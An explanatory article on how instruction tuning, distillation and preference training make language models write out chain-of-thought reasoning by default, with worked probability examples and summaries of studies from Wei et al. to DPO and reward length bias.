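# How instruction tuning and reinforcement shift a language model's default responses toward explicit reasoning

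## What a default response is, and what training can change about it

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can respond to an arithmetic word problem in more than one way. One such problem asks how many apples a child and father have together if the child has 3 and the father has 2 more than the child. The model might respond "5 apples", which is a direct answer because no written steps come before it. Here, it is wrong because 5 is the father's share alone. Another response works out that the father has 5, adds 3 and 5, and gives 8. Intermediate steps written before the final answer are explicit reasoning, which researchers mostly call chain of thought. Wang and Zhou (2024) use the apple problem in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* to show that one model can produce both responses with no change to its weights.

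Language models have often given direct answers after pretraining, but they tend to write out the steps unasked after further training. Researchers disagree about whether the further training adds reasoning ability or mainly makes a response the model could already produce its default. These are easy to confuse because either could raise test scores.

### From tokens to responses

Before text reaches a model, software cuts it into tokens: words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A decoding rule picks one of them, the program appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

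p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same response every time. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling favor the most probable tokens more strongly.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) emphasizes that greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable response as a whole. Suppose 40% of a model's responses open with token A and all continue identically, while 60% open with token B and split evenly between two continuations. Greedy decoding opens with B, even though the most probable response opens with A and has a probability of 40%, compared with 30% for each response that opens with B. Looking only at greedy output can hide much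 of what a model assigns probability to.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of given example responses. When the examples pair requests with good responses, this is called instruction tuning. Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement with checkable answers (often called RLVR), the model generates responses, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the responses with right answers more probable. Developers use this last stage to make reasoning models, which write long explicit reasoning before they answer. Some experiments apply reinforcement directly to a base model, without the stages in between.

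In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. All these stages change the policy by moving probability from some responses to others.

A "base" model today may already have trained on many examples of worked reasoning. Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is trained on a more selective mix of text late in pretraining, a phase called mid-training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found synthetic reasoning traces in that mix, 83% of which open with "Okay". Findings about base models from 2022 may therefore not apply to Olmo-3-7B.

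### Ability and tendency

A default response is what a model usually produces when the prompt does not say how to answer. The model's policy assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x, so a default can be defined more exactly by the probability of each kind of response. The probability of explicit reasoning is the sum of p(y | x) over all responses that contain written steps before the answer. If that sum is 0.1, the model answers directly by default, but about one in ten sampled responses still includes steps.

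The figure also depends on the prompt format. A base model given only a question may continue writing the question instead of answering it. Wang and Zhou put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it to prevent this, so their "no prompting" results are for one particular format.

A model's ability is separate from its default response. In an invented example, a model gets a problem right 80% of the time when it writes steps and 20% when it doesn't, and it writes steps in 10% of its responses. Its chance of a correct answer on one try, called pass@1, is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. If training raises the share of responses with steps to 90% and changes nothing else, pass@1 rises to 74%, although the model's accuracy with steps and its accuracy without them are unchanged. Even before this training, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent samples (pass@10) was about 95%.

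*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success in their account, but a propensity, meaning a systematic tendency to produce some behaviour, can be too weak or too strong for the task, so success is most likely within a band. They model this by multiplying two logistic curves, one rising at the band's lower edge and one falling at its upper edge. Capability and propensity together predicted model behaviour better than either did alone. Their experiments covered traits such as risk aversion and a bias between red and blue. They did not test explicit reasoning, but a band seems to fit it too, because a model can write too many steps as well as too few.

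### Two places where training can act

Any response divides into an opening and the rest, and its probability divides with it:

p(opening, rest | prompt) = p(opening | prompt) × p(rest | prompt, opening)

Wang and colleagues build their study on this factorisation. Training can change the first factor by making a response more likely to start in a way that leads to steps. In the apple problem, the model would start with "You" more often and "5" less often. Training can also change the second factor, which is what follows a given start, for example by making the arithmetic more reliable. The model would then start with "You" as often as before but make fewer mistakes afterwards.

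The equation is a rule of probability and can't show which factor a given training run changed. To find out, researchers use prefilling, which means they supply the first tokens of the response and let the model continue. If they prefill the same opening before and after training, any difference in the continuation must come from the second factor. Both factors come from the same weights, so one update will normally shift both a little. The division is also useful only when the opening is short. If the opening covered most of a solution, nearly everything training did would count as a change in how responses start.

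### Why the steps can help

A transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. This limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before the first token of an answer, however hard the problem is. Written steps raise the limit because each new token becomes input that the next pass can build on. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the intuition that without steps, the network's depth bounds the serial computation, and that with T intermediate tokens, the possible number of serial computations grows to T.

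The tokens also act as storage. Proofs in this area typically have a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how the generated tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape while the transformer carries out the machine's steps one at a time. Similarly, once a response contains the words "he has 5 apples", the model only has to add two numbers that are already in the text.

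How much intermediate steps add to what a transformer can compute depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that steps add only a little if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer gains the ability to recognise every regular language (roughly, any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check). With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These results depend on standard conjectures and on particular variants of the architecture. They also concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, which training may never find.

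Experiments suggest that, at least in the models tested, extra tokens improve accuracy only when they contain something useful and come before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had models write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as when the models answered directly. It was also about the same when they wrote their reasoning after the answer.

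### Finding the reasoning in 2022

Wei and colleagues got models to reason explicitly by putting examples of such reasoning in the prompt. In one illustration, a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer, but when the same example included the steps, it worked through the subtraction and addition and reached 9. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, eight worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models much below 100 billion parameters gained nothing because their chains of thought were fluent but illogical.

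It is unclear, though, whether worked examples bring out a method the model already had or teach it one on the spot. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples and added a single sentence, "Let's think step by step", where the answer would begin. The model continued from there, and a second prompt then drew out the final number. A GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

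The prompt's exact wording mattered less than whether it encouraged the model to reason. On MultiArith, the model scored 77.3% with "First," and 57.5% with "Let's think", but only 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!"

The jump to 78.7% came from text-davinci-002, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly rated samples, according to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*. The result therefore doesn't quite show what base models can do, though people often cite it as proof. The original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a true base model, rose from 3.3% to 19.0%, and smaller versions barely improved. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 25.5% to 66.1%. So the effect exists without instruction tuning, but its size varies a lot from model to model.

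The lower figure doesn't measure a default either, because the prompt in the comparison condition ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which all but forces a number to come next. Kojima and colleagues showed that accuracy was far higher after one imposed opening than after the other, but they did not establish how often the model would have written steps without a push in either direction.

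Writing out steps did not always help. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. In some of the MultiArith failures, the response reached the right number but kept going and ended on a wrong one. These failures look like the upper edge of the band that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe.

### Finding it without a prompt

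Wang and Zhou dropped the added sentence as well and changed only the decoding. They start with the plain question-and-answer layout, take the ten most probable first tokens, and have the model continue greedily from each, which gives ten responses. For each response, they average the gap in probability between the top two candidates at each token of the final answer. They then choose the response with the largest average gap, without needing to know the correct answer.

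In one of their examples, the question is the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The greedy response from PaLM-2 Large, a later Google model, was $60, with a gap of 0.029. Starting with the tenth-ranked first token, "We", led to a worked solution ending in the correct $64, with a gap of 0.994. Among the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the responses chosen this way contained explicit reasoning.

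On the full GSM8K test, the procedure raised the base version of PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 67.8%. Mistral-7B, a much smaller base model, rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. Ordinary sampling gave no such gain. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral scored 7.5%, below its 9.9% with greedy decoding. Wang and Zhou attribute this to the model's strong tendency to start with a direct answer, which leaves little variety in the sampled first tokens. These results are strong evidence of unused ability, since the models can reach good solutions from openings they rarely choose.

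Forcing a different first token can't make a model carry out steps it is unable to do, so the method's gains shrink on harder problems. It also generates ten responses for every one it keeps. When the task was to track whether a coin was still heads up, accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that correct reasoning was usually present when a solution took one or two steps and became hard to find at three or more.

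Base models have since changed. Karan and Du tried another form of decoding on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained heavily on mathematics. Their sampler repeatedly rewrites the response from a random point onwards and tends to keep versions to which the base model assigns a higher overall probability. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. The base model's ordinary responses already averaged 600 tokens, compared with 671 for the reinforced model. This suggests that the base model already wrote out steps by default and that the gain came from better steps.

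That may also explain why Karan and Du gained by favouring probable responses, whereas Wang and Zhou's accuracy on the first 100 GSM8K questions fell from 44% to 37% when they ranked their ten responses by overall probability. A response's overall probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a short direct answer scores high largely because it has few tokens. If a model rarely gives such answers, probability becomes a better guide to quality. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), this kind of sharpening helps only where the base model is already reasonably suited to the task.

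In the most recent case, Wang and colleagues raised Olmo-3-7B's score on the same competition problems from 42% to 78% by prefilling just two tokens. A version trained with reinforcement scored 75%. Olmo's responses already averaged about 4,800 tokens without the prefill, and averaged about 6,700 with it. Some other openings led to responses roughly twice as long as that, but scored worse than no fixed opening.

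## Instruction tuning: learning to answer from written examples

Prefilling and special decoding rules bring out written steps without changing the model. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights, so that steps can appear under ordinary decoding. For a prompt x and an example response y of T tokens, it minimises the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

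The sum in brackets is the logarithm of the probability of the whole example, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to produce it. Pretraining uses the same formula on running text. In instruction tuning, the sum normally excludes the prompt's tokens.

The loss has no separate term for whether the answer is correct, and a token in the final answer counts as much as the word "First" at the start of the working. In an example with 150 tokens of working and a 3-token answer, 98% of the terms in the loss come from the working, so the model mostly learns to reproduce the working, including its layout, length and opening words. An example with only the 3-token answer trains the model just as effectively to answer immediately.

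A training step pushes hardest on the example tokens that the model gives a low probability. The model computes a score for every possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities. The training step pushes up the score of the example's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. The push is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05, but only 0.2 for one with a probability of 0.8. Suppose a base model rarely opens its response to the apple problem with "You", while the examples always do. Training then pushes much harder on that first token than on arithmetic phrases the model already predicts well.

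### Why a mix of examples gives a mix of responses

Suppose that 30% of the examples for one kind of question show steps and 70% give only the answer, with nothing in the prompts to tell them apart. Let q be the probability that the model writes steps. The average loss from this choice is −[0.3 log q + 0.7 log(1 − q)], which is lowest at q = 0.3. A model that fits its examples well will therefore show steps in about 30% of its sampled responses.

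Decoding can greatly change the share of responses that show steps. If the first token determines whether a response shows steps, with a probability of 0.7 on "8" (no steps) and 0.3 on "You" (steps), sampling at a temperature of 0.5 cuts the share with steps to about 16%, and greedy decoding never shows them. But if the model splits the 0.7 evenly among four numbers, each gets only 0.175. "You" is then the most probable token, so greedy decoding shows steps every time.

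The prompts may also differ. If the prompts for the 30% of examples with steps all include a phrase asking for steps, a model fits the data best by writing steps when the phrase is there and answering directly when it isn't. Its default is then a direct answer, even though 30% of the examples contain steps. Much of the early work on instruction tuning trained models in roughly this way.

### Short answers first, then written reasoning

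Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, turned 62 existing datasets into instructions, with ten templates for each, and tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on them to produce FLAN. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets from kinds of task it had not trained on. Some training tasks, such as translation, needed responses of a sentence or more. For classification tasks, the prompt listed the permitted answers and the example response was one of them. No response could exceed 256 tokens. Data like these favour direct answers, although the tests scored accuracy and did not count how often FLAN wrote out reasoning steps.

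Much of what instruction tuning teaches a model may be what an answer should look like. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained some models on task descriptions reduced to the permitted outputs, and others on demonstrations with wrong answers. These models did about as well as models trained on the originals. With little training data, an instruction-tuned model reached 43% exact matches on classification tasks, compared with 42.6% for a random baseline and 30% for the untuned model.

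In 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google expanded the mix to 1,836 tasks and used it to train the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM and the smaller Flan-T5 models. Nine of the datasets included written reasoning. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues measured the effect of these nine by training a 3-billion-parameter model with and without them. The scores below are for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that were not in the training mix.

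| Training mix | Direct answer, no examples in prompt | Steps, no examples in prompt | Direct answer, examples in prompt | Steps, examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 26.2 | 33.9 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
| Without written reasoning | 18.2 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 12.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, writing steps raised the score of the model trained on the full mix by 7.7 points but did not help the model trained without written reasoning. With examples, writing steps lowered both scores, by 4 points for the full-mix model and 18 for the other. On tasks from the training mix, leaving out the written reasoning barely mattered (73.3 against 73.8). The written-reasoning tasks, a tiny fraction of the mix, thus had a large effect on how useful the steps were. But the prompts in these tests asked for steps, so the results reflect the quality of the reasoning rather than whether the models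 write steps by default.

*The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) attributes the poor reasoning of smaller models to an imbalance in their training data, where nine tasks included reasoning and 1,827 did not. Kim, Joo and colleagues report that Flan-T5 and other small models often wrote no reasoning even after "Let's think step by step". To test the models' reasoning, they had to force them to write at least eight tokens of it. This is some of the clearest evidence from the period that the mix of training data sets a model's default, since the tendency to answer directly was strong enough to override a request for steps.

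To remedy this, Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5 on 1.84 million pieces of written reasoning covering 1,060 tasks. OpenAI's Codex model wrote the reasoning from a few demonstrations and the correct answer, so it only had to explain the answer, not find it. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 scored 34.1% on BIG-Bench Hard with reasoning steps and 37.1% without. Afterward it scored 38.4% with steps and 36.2% without, so steps now helped. The 11-billion-parameter version improved in both conditions, to 42.2% with steps and 42.6% without.

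Even this does not show that the model's default changed. Kim and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts in both training and testing, so the model could have learned to write steps only when it sees that phrase. Their other test, on multiple-choice tasks, compared the probabilities of the listed options, so the model didn't write anything. Neither test would detect whether a model works through problems unasked, as ChatGPT does with arithmetic.

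### A thousand examples, and then no instructions at all

While the Flan mixes grew to millions of examples, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000. Three quarters of these came from community forums such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the tuned model's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback 65% of the time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people, a view they named the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

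Many of the responses that Zhou and colleagues wrote themselves acknowledged the question before answering it. They noticed in early trials that this consistent opening generally improved the model. They guessed, but did not test, that it worked somewhat like "Let's think step by step", a prompt that elicits explicit reasoning.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues removed the prompts from LIMA's data and trained models on the responses alone. Hewitt recalls in a blog post with the same title that he expected the model to produce nonsense. Instead, a judge model preferred its responses to those of a normally tuned Llama-2-7B 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model's responses were preferred only 2.4% of the time. The results were nearly the same for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction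 data in its pretraining.

Hewitt and colleagues explain this with a ranking test. They checked whether a model gave the right response to a request a higher probability than the response to a different request. The base Llama model passed 80.4% of the time and the tuned one 77.4%. The base model could already match responses to requests, but it gave other kinds of text, such as a continuation of the prompt, a higher probability than any good response. Raising the probability of good responses in general was enough for the model to produce the right one.

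They also trained models on a single narrow task. One training set had 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of maths problems with step-by-step solutions. Llama-2-7B trained on this set beat the normally tuned model 23.7% of the time on general requests, and a model trained on 571 poems did about as well. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, a maths-tuned model mostly gives an ordinary recipe.

A model can therefore use a response style mainly for requests like those it was trained on. The closer a request was to a GSM8K problem, the more the response looked like a GSM8K solution. However, the model ended most of its responses, whatever the subject, with four hash marks and a whole number, as GSM8K solutions do. Training on worked maths might make written steps the default mainly for maths, in line with the rest of the style, or for every subject, as happened with the hash marks. Hewitt and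 colleagues' data can't settle which, because they measured overall similarity and not the presence of steps.

Chess was an exception to the general pattern. A model trained on records of chess games responded to almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because the games begin with one of very few moves, such as "1. e4". If so, training on examples of reasoning that all open with the same word might affect responses to more kinds of requests than training on examples with varied openings. This is a guess, but it is worth testing because many examples in Olmo-3-7B's training data open with "Okay".

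A final experiment, which involved no training, shows how simple the change can be. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's token probabilities by those of three handwritten rules. One gradually raised the chance of ending the response, another penalised repeated words, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 fixed words. With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons, about the same as the model trained on GSM8K.

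### Distilling long reasoning

By 2025, reasoning models were writing traces thousands of tokens long, with false starts and checks. Developers found that they could pass this style on to another model by fine-tuning it on the traces, a method called distillation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with traces from a Gemini reasoning model and chose 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Most were questions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they would train, had got wrong. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

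Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one more problem out of 30 than training on the selected 1,000. A random 1,000 gave 36.7%, which suggests the selection mattered, although the gap is only four problems. Muennighoff and colleagues also kept traces with wrong answers, and their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the selected 1,000 as correct.

In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1%. Its starting score was 16.5%, rather than the 26.7% in Muennighoff and colleagues' test, because Ye, Huang and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled responses per problem while Muennighoff and colleagues used greedy decoding. Other details of the test set-ups may also differ. The LIMO model also scored 44.6% on the 2025 competition, according to the project's public page (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025). Those problems appeared after Qwen2.5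 was released, so its pretraining data is very unlikely to have included them.

More examples of the wrong kind made the model worse. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 worked maths solutions from an older dataset, its AIME score fell to 6.5%. They also sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels by how well each step was explained and checked. Training on the best level gave a score about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

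The choice of model mattered even more. Qwen1.5-32B has the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5-32B, but its pretraining data were weaker, particularly in maths and code. After training on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on the easier MATH500, where Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.8%. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that a few examples suffice only when pretraining has supplied the knowledge. That seems right, though the comparison can't show whether Qwen2.5 did better because it knew more mathematics or because it had already seen text that resembled long reasoning.

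#### What the traces have to contain

Yu, Liang and colleagues (*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, 2026) tested whether the reasoning a model is trained on has to be right. They had a small Qwen3 model attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained separate models on each set. Across several models, training only on traces with wrong answers gave 94.7% of the maths improvement that training on the correct-answer traces did.

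Qwen3-4B-Base got about 13% of the training problems right before training. After training only on wrong solutions to those problems, it got 34.6% right, compared with 36.4% for the version trained on correct solutions, so it had evidently not memorised the wrong answers. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish with a readable answer, since base models often don't. But this can't explain all of it, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had instruction tuning, improved from 25.7% to 31.3% on tests outside maths after training on wrong traces.

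Training also works on problems that a model can already solve. Yu and colleagues kept only the 643 problems that Qwen3-14B-Base had solved in at least seven of eight attempts, and sampled many traces for each. Training on these gave nearly the same improvement as training on the 3,000 random problems. Ye and colleagues had found that training on harder problems gave AIME scores up to 16 points higher. The two results may be compatible, because Ye and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that writes more on harder problems. Their harder problems therefore also supplied longer demonstrations.

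Training on few problems can still involve many traces, however. When Yu and colleagues reduced the number of problems from 16,000 to 500 without losing accuracy, they raised the number of attempts per problem from 4 to 128. Trained on only 512 correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on five maths tests, and adding 2,560 wrong ones raised this to 26.4%. They also cite work by Du and colleagues in which 20 to 50 high-quality traces brought some gain. The number of traces needed therefore depends on the model and on how much improvement one wants.

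The loss function affects whether a model learns the long reasoning style. Some researchers replace −log p with −p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. This multiplies each token's gradient by p, so training nearly ignores unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues found that this helped when training on short solutions averaging 426 tokens but did badly on reasoning traces averaging about 9,000. Such traces have more points where the next token is hard to predict, such as where the reasoning turns back. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with −p apparently learned to write long responses without learning when to stop, since it wrote more than 20,000 tokens per response, compared with roughly 13,000 with the usual loss.

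#### Where it works badly

Small models often gain less. *MI-Distillation* (2026) warns that long traces can be hard for a small model to imitate, especially if they are unlike anything it would write itself, and *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (2026) raises the same problem. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, correct traces raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores on tests outside maths by about 10 points and the 1.7-billion-parameter version's by about 6. In 2021, instruction tuning even made FLAN models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

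Models also copy faults of style. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that distilled models can reproduce long, unnecessary reasoning along with the useful part. The loss does not penalize the unnecessary reasoning.

The new default is not permanent either. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a reasoning model reasons less after developers fine-tune it on data with only short answers, such as a medical dataset without written reasoning. The same loss that makes long reasoning traces more probable when the training examples contain them makes them less probable when the examples contain only short answers.

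### Did the examples teach reasoning or reveal it?

Muennighoff and colleagues believe that their 1,000 examples "just" activated an ability that Qwen2.5 had gained from reasoning text in pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result the same way. A set of 817 examples seems too small to teach competition mathematics from nothing, and wrong solutions seem even less likely to teach it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reviews evidence that adding facts at this stage tends to make a model less consistent and more likely to make things up.

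The objections are strongest against LIMA's original claim. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares two kinds of 1,000-example training sets for Llama-3-8B. Training on examples from the task itself, either GSM8K or questions that require combining several facts, worked far better than training on LIMA's general examples. So a good conversational style is not enough to bring out reasoning. But GSM8K examples show how to set out a calculation, so they could reveal an ability that LIMA's examples left unused. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of ordinary chat tuning is superficial but argues that reasoning may be less so.

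Results from larger datasets also complicate the idea that tuning only switches on an existing ability. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, well above s1's 50.0%. But the two models also had different teachers, which may explain some of the gap. In a comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, two models, each trained on 17,000 examples, scored 43.3% and 63.3%, and the better one had learned from R1.

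Part of the dispute is over words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis appeal to different things: how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, or how much a prompt can do alone. It proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does the job. Yu and colleagues avoid the word "superficial" and say that distillation teaches a model to organise its existing knowledge into sustained steps. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how ability is defined. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such training as "eliciting and enhancing" reasoning.

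Muennighoff and colleagues sampled the untuned Qwen model 64 times per problem and took the most common answer, but it still did not catch up with s1. This shows that the tuned model's advantage isn't only that it gives more consistent answers. It doesn't show that the untuned model lacked the solutions, because a correct answer that appears in 3 of 64 samples loses the vote. Pass@64 would count that answer, since it requires only one correct sample. Prefilling both models with the same opening would separate the effect of better openings from that of better reasoning.

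## Preference training: when raters reward answers that show their steps

Preference training needs only a judgement of which of two responses is better, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs a written example for every prompt. People can usually judge a response more easily than write one. The two responses often come from the model itself. If it sometimes writes steps and sometimes doesn't, raters end up comparing the two styles, whether or not anyone asked them to.

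*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers sample pairs of responses from a fine-tuned model, and raters (people or another model) pick the better response in each pair. Developers then train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

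### Turning choices into scores

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two responses, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring answer 55%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

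Everything that sways the raters goes into this one score. If the responses with steps are also longer and more often right, we can't tell from the choices alone which of these qualities the raters liked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions fit the same choices, and collecting more choices doesn't solve the problem.

### How a slight preference becomes a default

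The reinforcement stage maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. (It is the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the new policy's responses.) A larger β makes moving more costly. This problem has an exact solution:

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each response's old probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends exponentially on its reward.

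Suppose that 10% of a model's responses to some kind of question contain steps, and that each of these earns 0.2 more reward than the rest. The odds of steps start at 1 to 9, or 0.11. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e^(0.2/0.1) = e², about 7.4, which raises them to 0.82, or a 45% share of responses. With β = 0.05, the factor is e⁴, about 55, and the share becomes 86%. With β = 1, the share would be only 12%.

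A reward gap of 0.2 means that raters pick the response with steps just 55% of the time. So a preference too slight to notice in a small sample can turn an occasional style into the usual one. Researchers often set β to 0.1 or less, but its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

The formula only rescales existing probabilities. If every response with steps gets the same bonus, these responses become more common but no more accurate. In the invented model from earlier, which is right 80% of the time with steps and 20% without, pass@1 would still rise from 26% to 47% if the share of responses with steps rose from 10% to 45%.

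Preference training can also make steps more common when raters don't care about them. Suppose the raters of that same model reward only correct answers, again by 0.2 and with β = 0.1. Responses with steps are right more often, so their share still rises from 10% to 23%. An increase in steps after preference training therefore doesn't prove that raters preferred to see them.

Real training runs normally stop short of the exact solution, but a modest bonus can still change most of a model's responses. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, showed this with a worthless feature, adding half a standard deviation of reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". At the start of training, 3% of sampled responses from a model that replied directly contained the word. The figure was still 3% after 40 steps, then rose to 19% after 70 and 95% after 100.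 In a model that reasoned before replying, it rose faster, from 1% to 96% by step 70.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to reach the same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula for the new policy so that the reward stands alone:

r(x, y) = β log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Read this way, any policy implies a reward for each response, based on how much more probable the response has become. Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. That leaves a loss that developers can compute directly, where w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z):

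L = −log σ( β log [p_new(w | x) / p_old(w | x)] − β log [p_new(l | x) / p_old(l | x)] )

This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on a fixed set of pairs, much as supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and updates are largest for pairs that the implied rewards rank in the wrong order. If every pair compares a response with steps to one without, and raters prefer the one with steps 55% of the time, the loss is lowest when that response's implied reward is 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the share of responses with steps again rises from 10% to 45%.

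The loss has a weakness that matters for long reasoning. It depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response loses probability faster.

### What raters reward

The best-documented preference is for longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues put a 7-billion-parameter Llama model through the full pipeline on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human judgements, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. They then grouped responses into bands of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Gains within bands accounted for 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. The rest came from moving to longer responses.

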